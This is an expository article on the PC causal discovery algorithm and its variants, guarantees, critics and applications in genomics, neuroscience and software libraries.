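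PC-stable usually runs more tests than PC, because it works from longer lists of neighbours. In simulations with 1,000 variables, 50 observations and α at 0.04, PC-stable ran about 801,000 tests on average and PC about 662,000. PC-stable took 15% longer at that α, but only 3% or 4% longer at most lower values. Its skeletons had fewer edges and fewer errors at every α tried. With 50 variables and 1,000 observations, the two versions produced equally accurate skeletons. Order dependence in the skeleton therefore matters mainly when there are many variables and few observations.

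Gene-expression data are often of this kind. Colombo and Maathuis analysed the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast cultures, using 26 orderings of the genes. PC found between 5,015 and 5,159 edges each time, but only 1,478 edges appeared in every run. It produced about 4,800 arrows per run, of which only seven appeared in all 26. PC-stable found the same 2,086 edges every time, including all 1,478 that PC had found in every run.

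Even when the skeleton does not depend on the order of the variables, the arrows can, because the separating sets can still depend on it. Suppose coughing is such a good sign of infection that exposure and fever test as independent given either one. PC-stable deletes the edge between exposure and fever in any case, but it records whichever set it tries first. If that set is {infection}, it correctly finds no collider at infection. If it is {coughing}, it wrongly orients the edges so that exposure and fever both cause infection.

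Conservative PC, which Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang introduced in 2006, deals with this by looking for every separating set among the neighbours of the outer two variables. It accepts a collider only if the middle variable is in none of these sets, and rules one out only if the variable is in all of them. Otherwise it marks the triple as ambiguous and does not use it to orient edges. Colombo and Maathuis found that this left very few triples unambiguous, so they proposed a majority rule, which accepts a collider if the middle variable is in fewer than half of the sets and treats only an exact tie as ambiguous.

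Conservative PC and the majority rule give different results in the earlier example with the empty separating set. Exposure and fever are independent given infection, and also given infection and visits together. The tests wrongly find them independent given nothing as well. Infection is in two of the three separating sets, so conservative PC marks the triple as ambiguous, while the majority rule correctly finds no collider.

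Even then, two colliders may require opposite directions for the same edge. The software Colombo and Maathuis used kept whichever direction came last. They suggest drawing a double-headed arrow in such cases, which here marks only the conflict, not a hidden common cause. Most of the arrows PC had drawn in the yeast graph depended on arbitrary choices. Combined with PC-stable, both rules gave almost the same graph for every ordering, but only about 90 of its 2,086 edges had a direction.

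### Guarantees

Kalisch and Bühlmann proved in 2007 that PC can recover the correct CPDAG with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows, even when there are far more variables than observations. They assumed that the data are Gaussian and faithful to a causal graph. The number of variables may grow as fast as any fixed power of the sample size, but the largest number of neighbours any variable has must grow more slowly than the sample size. Nonzero partial correlations may shrink as the sample grows, but more slowly than 1/√n, and none may approach 1 or −1.

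The lower limit on partial correlations excludes near-cancellation, so it is a stronger form of faithfulness. In the proof, α also falls at a rate that depends on the smallest nonzero partial correlation, which users don't know. Colombo and Maathuis showed that the result holds for their versions under the same conditions.

This result does not give the number of errors to expect in a given sample. For linear Gaussian data without hidden common causes, Jahn and colleagues limit the false discovery rate, the share of the output's edges that one would have to delete to remove every dependence the true graph does not imply. This rate counts wrong arrows as well as wrong edges, because a false collider implies false dependences.

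Their algorithm, m-conservative PC, first estimates a separate undirected network that links any two variables that are dependent given all the others. It then tests each pair given every set of variables within m steps of one of the two in that network, instead of taking its conditioning sets from the graph it is pruning. This prevents a kind of error that conservative PC can make. Suppose X1 affects both X3 and X4, directly and through X2, and the direct and indirect effects cancel. PC and conservative PC immediately delete the edges X1 – X3 and X1 – X4. They then never condition on X1 when they test X3 and X4, so they keep a false edge between those two. m-conservative PC still conditions on X1 and X2 together and removes that edge.

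The expected false discovery rate is at most

(Δ + 1)·α + p,

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours in the true graph and p is the highest probability that the estimated network lacks a true link. The independence tests must also give valid p-values, and a weak form of faithfulness must hold, which becomes weaker as m increases. With Δ = 3 and both α and p at 0.01, the limit is 5%. With α at 0.1, the level Jahn and colleagues used in some of their own tests, it is above 40%. The guarantee also applies only to the most accurate of the causal graphs that the output allows, so leaving many directions ambiguous makes it easier to meet.

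Jahn and colleagues tested the algorithm with m = 1 on three models in which effects cancelled exactly. Its false discoveries stayed close to zero, while PC and conservative PC both made errors. On random graphs with ten variables, its overall accuracy was similar to that of the other two. Jahn and colleagues also applied it to measurements from a laboratory light tunnel whose true causal graph is known, where it left many directions ambiguous.

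It is also slow, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of ambiguous triples. Only five of ten runs finished within five minutes with 20 variables and an average of three neighbours each, and none did with 25 variables and an average of five.

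## What it has achieved in genomics, neuroscience and software

The philosopher Paul Humphreys and the statistician David Freedman reviewed the 1993 book in *The Grand Leap* (1996, reprinted in a 2009 collection of Freedman's papers). They wrote that the advocates of such algorithms "have no real success stories to report". They granted that the algorithms were computationally impressive, but thought the algorithms solved a problem far removed from inferring causes from imperfect data.

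Freedman (1997), in *From Association to Causation via Regression*, set out the objection. He distinguished selecting people who have a characteristic from intervening to give it to them. In his invented figures, cervical cancer affects 100 in 100,000 women overall, but only 80 in 100,000 of those exposed to neither herpes nor chlamydia. Eliminating the two infections should lower the overall rate to 80 in 100,000 if they cause the cancer, but will leave it unchanged if they are only signs of exposure to a third infection, as epidemiologists believed. Both explanations fit the table, so nobody can determine which is true by analysing it.

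PC's inventors would reply that measuring more variables can settle such questions. Freedman answered that this works only if one assumes faithfulness, which nobody can check directly because it concerns unobserved quantities. Ruling out a hidden common cause also requires exact conditional independence. If the independence is only approximate, the whole association may be spurious. Freedman also asked why hidden influences should be so much less likely to cancel exactly than to be absent.

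Freedman also reworked some of the book's examples, including a regression by Timberlake and Williams on 72 countries. In that regression, foreign investment was associated with greater political exclusion when energy development and civil liberties were held fixed. Spirtes and colleagues objected that the plain correlation between investment and exclusion, −0.175, was small enough to be due to chance. Freedman set it to zero and ran the regression again. The coefficient for investment rose from 0.23 to 0.44, which he took to favour Timberlake and Williams. But holding a common effect fixed can also create a large coefficient between unrelated causes, so the recalculation does not settle which side was right. Freedman's stronger objection was that the calculation treats the 72 countries as a random sample from some larger set, an assumption Spirtes and colleagues neither state nor defend.

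Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1997) responded in the journal that had published the review. In a separate *Reply to Freedman* (listed on PhilArchive), Scheines stresses that the proofs of correctness depend on assumptions the book states clearly. That is true, but Freedman's main complaint was that nobody had shown that the assumptions held in the applications. In 1999 the two critics wrote that the replies had not changed their position.

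Glymour gave a better answer on cancellation in *Rabbit Hunting* (1999), a reply to another critic, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. He recalls an experiment in which Texas and Georgia paid randomly chosen people just released from prison. After a year, those who received the money had been rearrested as often as those who had not. The project's leaders still concluded that payments reduce crime. They supposed that the money also discouraged people from working, and that the resulting unemployment increased crime by exactly enough to offset the benefit. Glymour points out that if one took such explanations seriously, no randomized experiment could ever show that a treatment has no effect. His argument works against exact cancellation, but not against the near-cancellations that cause errors in tests on small samples.

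### Early applications

The 1993 book's study of academic psychologists shows what its authors counted as a success. Rodgers and Maranto (1989) had data on 86 men and 76 women, covering ability, the quality of their graduate programme and first job, early productivity, sex, publications and citations. None of the six causal models they drew from economics, sociology and psychology fitted the data. They then combined the models' edges, added two more and removed the edges that were not statistically significant, which gave a model that fitted well.

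Spirtes and colleagues ran PC on the published correlations at a significance level of 0.1, supplying only the time order of the variables. It immediately found all but one of the edges in Rodgers and Maranto's final model. At 0.05, it also missed the edge from early productivity to later publications. Spirtes and colleagues concluded that finding the essentials of the model required no social theory beyond common sense.

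This conclusion is reasonable, but it is about how to find a model, not whether the model is true. Rodgers and Maranto had fitted their model to the same correlations, so the agreement between the two models is not an independent check. An unmeasured common cause, such as ambition, could cause the same error in both. Spirtes and colleagues acknowledged that in their empirical examples they often did not know whether the algorithm had found the truth.

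Another of the book's examples came closer to a real test. Spirtes and colleagues used a small field sample of *Spartina*, a marsh grass, from the Cape Fear estuary to predict what influences its growth. Glymour later wrote that a greenhouse experiment confirmed the prediction, which had contradicted both regression and expert opinion. This is the kind of evidence Freedman wanted, although we can learn little from one correct prediction about how often the method succeeds.

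Work for NASA in the 1990s tested PC on more cases with known answers. In *How to Discover Composition with the PC Algorithm*, Glymour and Ramsey describe a project to identify carbonate minerals from the light that rocks reflect. The project treated the spectrum of an unknown rock as one variable and the spectra of pure minerals as the others, with the brightness at each wavelength as an observation. An edge between the rock and a mineral meant that the rock probably contained that mineral. Conditioning on the other minerals helped remove matches that arose only because two minerals had similar spectra.

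For 15 of 20 samples from the Mojave Desert, the program agreed with experts about whether any carbonate was present. The team also compared it with a NASA specialist, Ted Roush, on a library of rocks of known composition. Roush took twelve hours and made only one mistake on calcite and dolomite, the most common carbonates, but missed almost all the others. The program took a few minutes and found many more of the other carbonates, but made more mistakes on calcite and dolomite. It used only PC's edge-removal stage, so these results don't show whether PC orients arrows correctly.

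### Predicting the effects of gene knockouts

Genes allow a more systematic test, because biologists can disable them one at a time and measure the effects on the others. Predicting those effects requires turning PC's output into numbers. *Causal Inference Using Graphical Models with the R Package pcalg* (Kalisch, Mächler and colleagues, 2012) describes a method for this called IDA.

IDA first runs PC. Where PC leaves edges undirected, IDA works out which sets of variables could be the direct causes of X. For each set, it regresses Y on X and that set, and takes the coefficient of X as one estimate of X's effect on Y. The result is a list of possible effects, and the one closest to zero is a cautious estimate of the effect's size.

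Kalisch and colleagues illustrate this with 5,000 simulated observations of eight variables. For one pair, IDA estimates the effect as either 0.75 or 0.55, and the true effect is 0.71. Both estimates are well above zero, so the direction of the undirected edges hardly matters. For another pair, the estimates are 0.24 and 0.02, so a user could not tell whether there is any real effect. The true effect is 0.20. The estimates also assume that PC has found the right equivalence class.

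In 2010 Maathuis and colleagues tested IDA on yeast. They estimated effects from the 63 cultures of ordinary yeast that Colombo and Maathuis later reanalysed, and compared them with the effects observed in 234 strains that each lacked one gene. IDA picked out the largest effects better than the lasso and the elastic net, two regression methods designed for data with many more variables than observations. Kalisch and colleagues cite this study as IDA's validation on a large biological system.

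The yeast study answers part of Freedman's challenge, because it made predictions from undisturbed cells and checked them against interventions. But it tested a ranking of effects, which can be useful even when much of the graph is wrong. When PC was run on data from these cultures with the genes in different orders, almost none of the arrows it drew appeared in every run. Such a ranking could help someone choose which genes to disable next, but the graph is not a reliable map of how yeast genes regulate one another.

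Newer experiments allow tests on far more data. Chevalley and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*, compared PC and many other methods on measurements of individual human cells, including more than 200,000 in which researchers had silenced a gene. Nobody knows the full causal graph of a human cell, so the benchmark checks a predicted arrow partly by testing whether silencing the first gene changes the activity of the second. Poor scaling to large numbers of genes limited the existing methods. Those that used the silencing data did no better than those that used only undisturbed cells, although in simulations they usually do better. The result is a reason for caution about all such methods, including PC, and about comparisons based on simulations.

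### Connections and directions in the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly by tracking blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain called voxels. Researchers often average the signals from the voxels in a region, then try to infer which regions influence which. They can seldom test these influences by intervening, so most comparisons of methods use simulated brain data.

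*Network modelling methods for FMRI* (Smith et al., 2011) compared 38 methods under 28 simulated conditions. With good-quality data, several methods were good at detecting connections, including partial correlation and a group of Bayesian network methods to which PC belongs. Finding the directions of the connections was much harder, and no method did both reliably.

Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour replied the same year with two procedures used together. The first, IMaGES, combines data from several subjects and, at each step, adds the edge that most improves the total score across them. The second uses departures from the normal distribution to infer the directions of the edges. In most of Smith's conditions, more than 90% of the directions the procedures reported were correct, and the procedures found more than 80% of the true directions. Neither procedure is PC, so Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour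 were defending causal search in general, using information that PC with Fisher's z ignores.

In a later work, *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms of Mind using fMRI*, Ramsey and Glymour say that PC and several other algorithms find undirected connections with fair accuracy in the best simulations. They call inferring the directions of those connections "dicier", but add that fMRI signals are non-Gaussian enough for other techniques to help.

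Scale was a further problem, because a whole cortex contains tens of thousands of voxels. For this, Glymour's group turned to Fast Greedy Equivalence Search (FGES), which rates graphs with a score instead of testing independences. Ramsey, Glymour and colleagues (2016), in *A million variables and more*, explain that it starts with no edges, repeatedly adds the one that most improves the score, and then removes edges as long as doing so improves it further. For Gaussian data the score is

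2L − c·k·ln n,

where L measures how well a variable's proposed causes predict it (the log likelihood), k is the number of those causes plus one, and n is the number of observations. The second term penalizes extra edges, and a higher c gives a sparser graph. The program is fast partly because it stores scores that a new edge does not change and divides the work among many processors.

On 1,000 simulated observations, FGES gave these results:

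| Variables | True edges | Edges reported that were correct | True edges found | Arrowheads reported that were correct | True arrowheads found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 54 seconds |
| 30,000 | 60,000 | 99.8% | 86.7% | 99.2% | 84.5% | 3.4 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 83.1% | 90.6% | 11 hours |

All three used 120 processors, though a laptop also ran the problem with 30,000 variables and 30,000 edges in under six minutes. The simulated conditions were favourable, with linear relationships, strong effects and few edges per variable. When the variables had three categories and the graph had 30,000 variables and 60,000 edges, FGES found only 46% of the edges and 24% of the arrowheads.

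Ramsey and colleagues also ran FGES on 51,000 voxels covering the cortex of a person at rest. This showed that a search of that size was feasible, but there was no known graph to check the result against. FGES also shares PC's main assumptions. Hidden common causes make it add false edges, and it cannot represent feedback.

Brain regions often influence each other in both directions, forming feedback cycles. *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging*, a 2019 review, gives the assumption of no cycles as the main reason fMRI researchers made little use of Bayesian networks, with FGES as an exception. *Causal Discovery for fMRI data*, from 2023, adds that many causal discovery methods cannot handle hundreds of variables, and that FGES becomes slower and less accurate when a network is densely connected. *Fast Scalable and Accurate Discovery of DAGs*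 (Andrews, Ramsey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for densely connected networks that searches over possible orderings of the variables.

A 2025 study, *Whole-brain causal discovery using fMRI*, considered only methods that can learn cycles, which excluded PC. But one of the methods it chose, FASK, finds connections with an edge-removal search descended from PC's first stage, then uses the skewness of the signals to direct them. PC's first stage was also more useful than its second in the NASA project.

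### Why two programs can give different graphs

Most people who use PC run it from a software library. Tetrad, which Glymour's group began in the 1980s, is free and still under development, and it includes both PC and FGES. The main alternatives for the statistical language R are pcalg and bnlearn. Python users can choose among causal-learn, pgmpy and gCastle.

Averin and colleagues compared the last five in a survey published in August 2026. All five offer PC-stable and let users supply prior knowledge and their own independence tests. They differ in other respects:

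| Library | Also offers original PC | Runs tests in parallel | Can limit conditioning sets in PC | Logs PC's test results | Offers FCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pcalg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| bnlearn | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| causal-learn | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| pgmpy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| gCastle | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

All five libraries have built-in tests for linear Gaussian data and categorical data, but only causal-learn has a built-in kernel test for nonlinear relationships. Users may get different graphs from two libraries if they run the default test in one and a kernel test in the other, use original PC in one and PC-stable in the other, or leave α at different default values.

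Limiting the size of the conditioning sets can change the causal conclusion even when every test is correct. In the earlier example, PC removes the edge between infection and doctor's visits only by conditioning on both fever and coughing. If the user allows only one conditioning variable at a time, that edge stays. PC still finds that fever and coughing collide at visits, then applies Meek's third rule and draws an arrow from infection to visits, which represents a direct effect that does not exist.

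Programs also need a rule for tests when the sample is too small. In the 1993 book, Spirtes and colleagues treated categorical variables as dependent whenever the sample had fewer than ten observations per cell to be fitted. Five variables with three values each have 243 combinations, so a test involving all of them could need up to 2,430 observations. With 1,000, their program would keep the edge without testing it, while a program that ran the test anyway might find no clear dependence and delete the edge.

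Some differences are only in how the graph is drawn. When a graph contains at least one arrow, pcalg draws undirected edges as double-headed arrows, which in FCI's output stand for hidden common causes. To reproduce a published graph, one needs to know the library and its version, the test, α, the variant of PC, the rule for colliders, any limit on the conditioning sets and, for original PC, the order of the variables.

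### Glymour's later view of PC

In their paper on composition, Glymour and Ramsey call PC "but one, and in many circumstances not the best" of many search algorithms. They were responding to philosophers who had argued over whether PC could discover what things are made of, rather than what causes what. Baumgartner and Casini had shown that PC fails in some deterministic systems. If A fixes the value of B, and B causes C, then B cannot vary once A is known. B and C therefore test as independent given A, and PC wrongly deletes the edge between them.

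Glymour and Ramsey accept this objection but deny that it rules out discovering composition. Bronze always contains copper, for example, but copper also occurs without bronze, so the presence of one only partly determines the presence of the other. They simulated 1,000 cases with relationships of this kind, and both PC and FGES recovered the right graph. They caution that they had not tried other probabilities systematically, and doubt that scientists would need an algorithm for data in which the components were already known.

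Their remark compares PC with other search algorithms, many of which Glymour's own group developed. But Glymour, Ramsey and Wang argue in *How PC Can Discover “Constitution”* that PC is more reliable than the methods most researchers use on non-experimental data.
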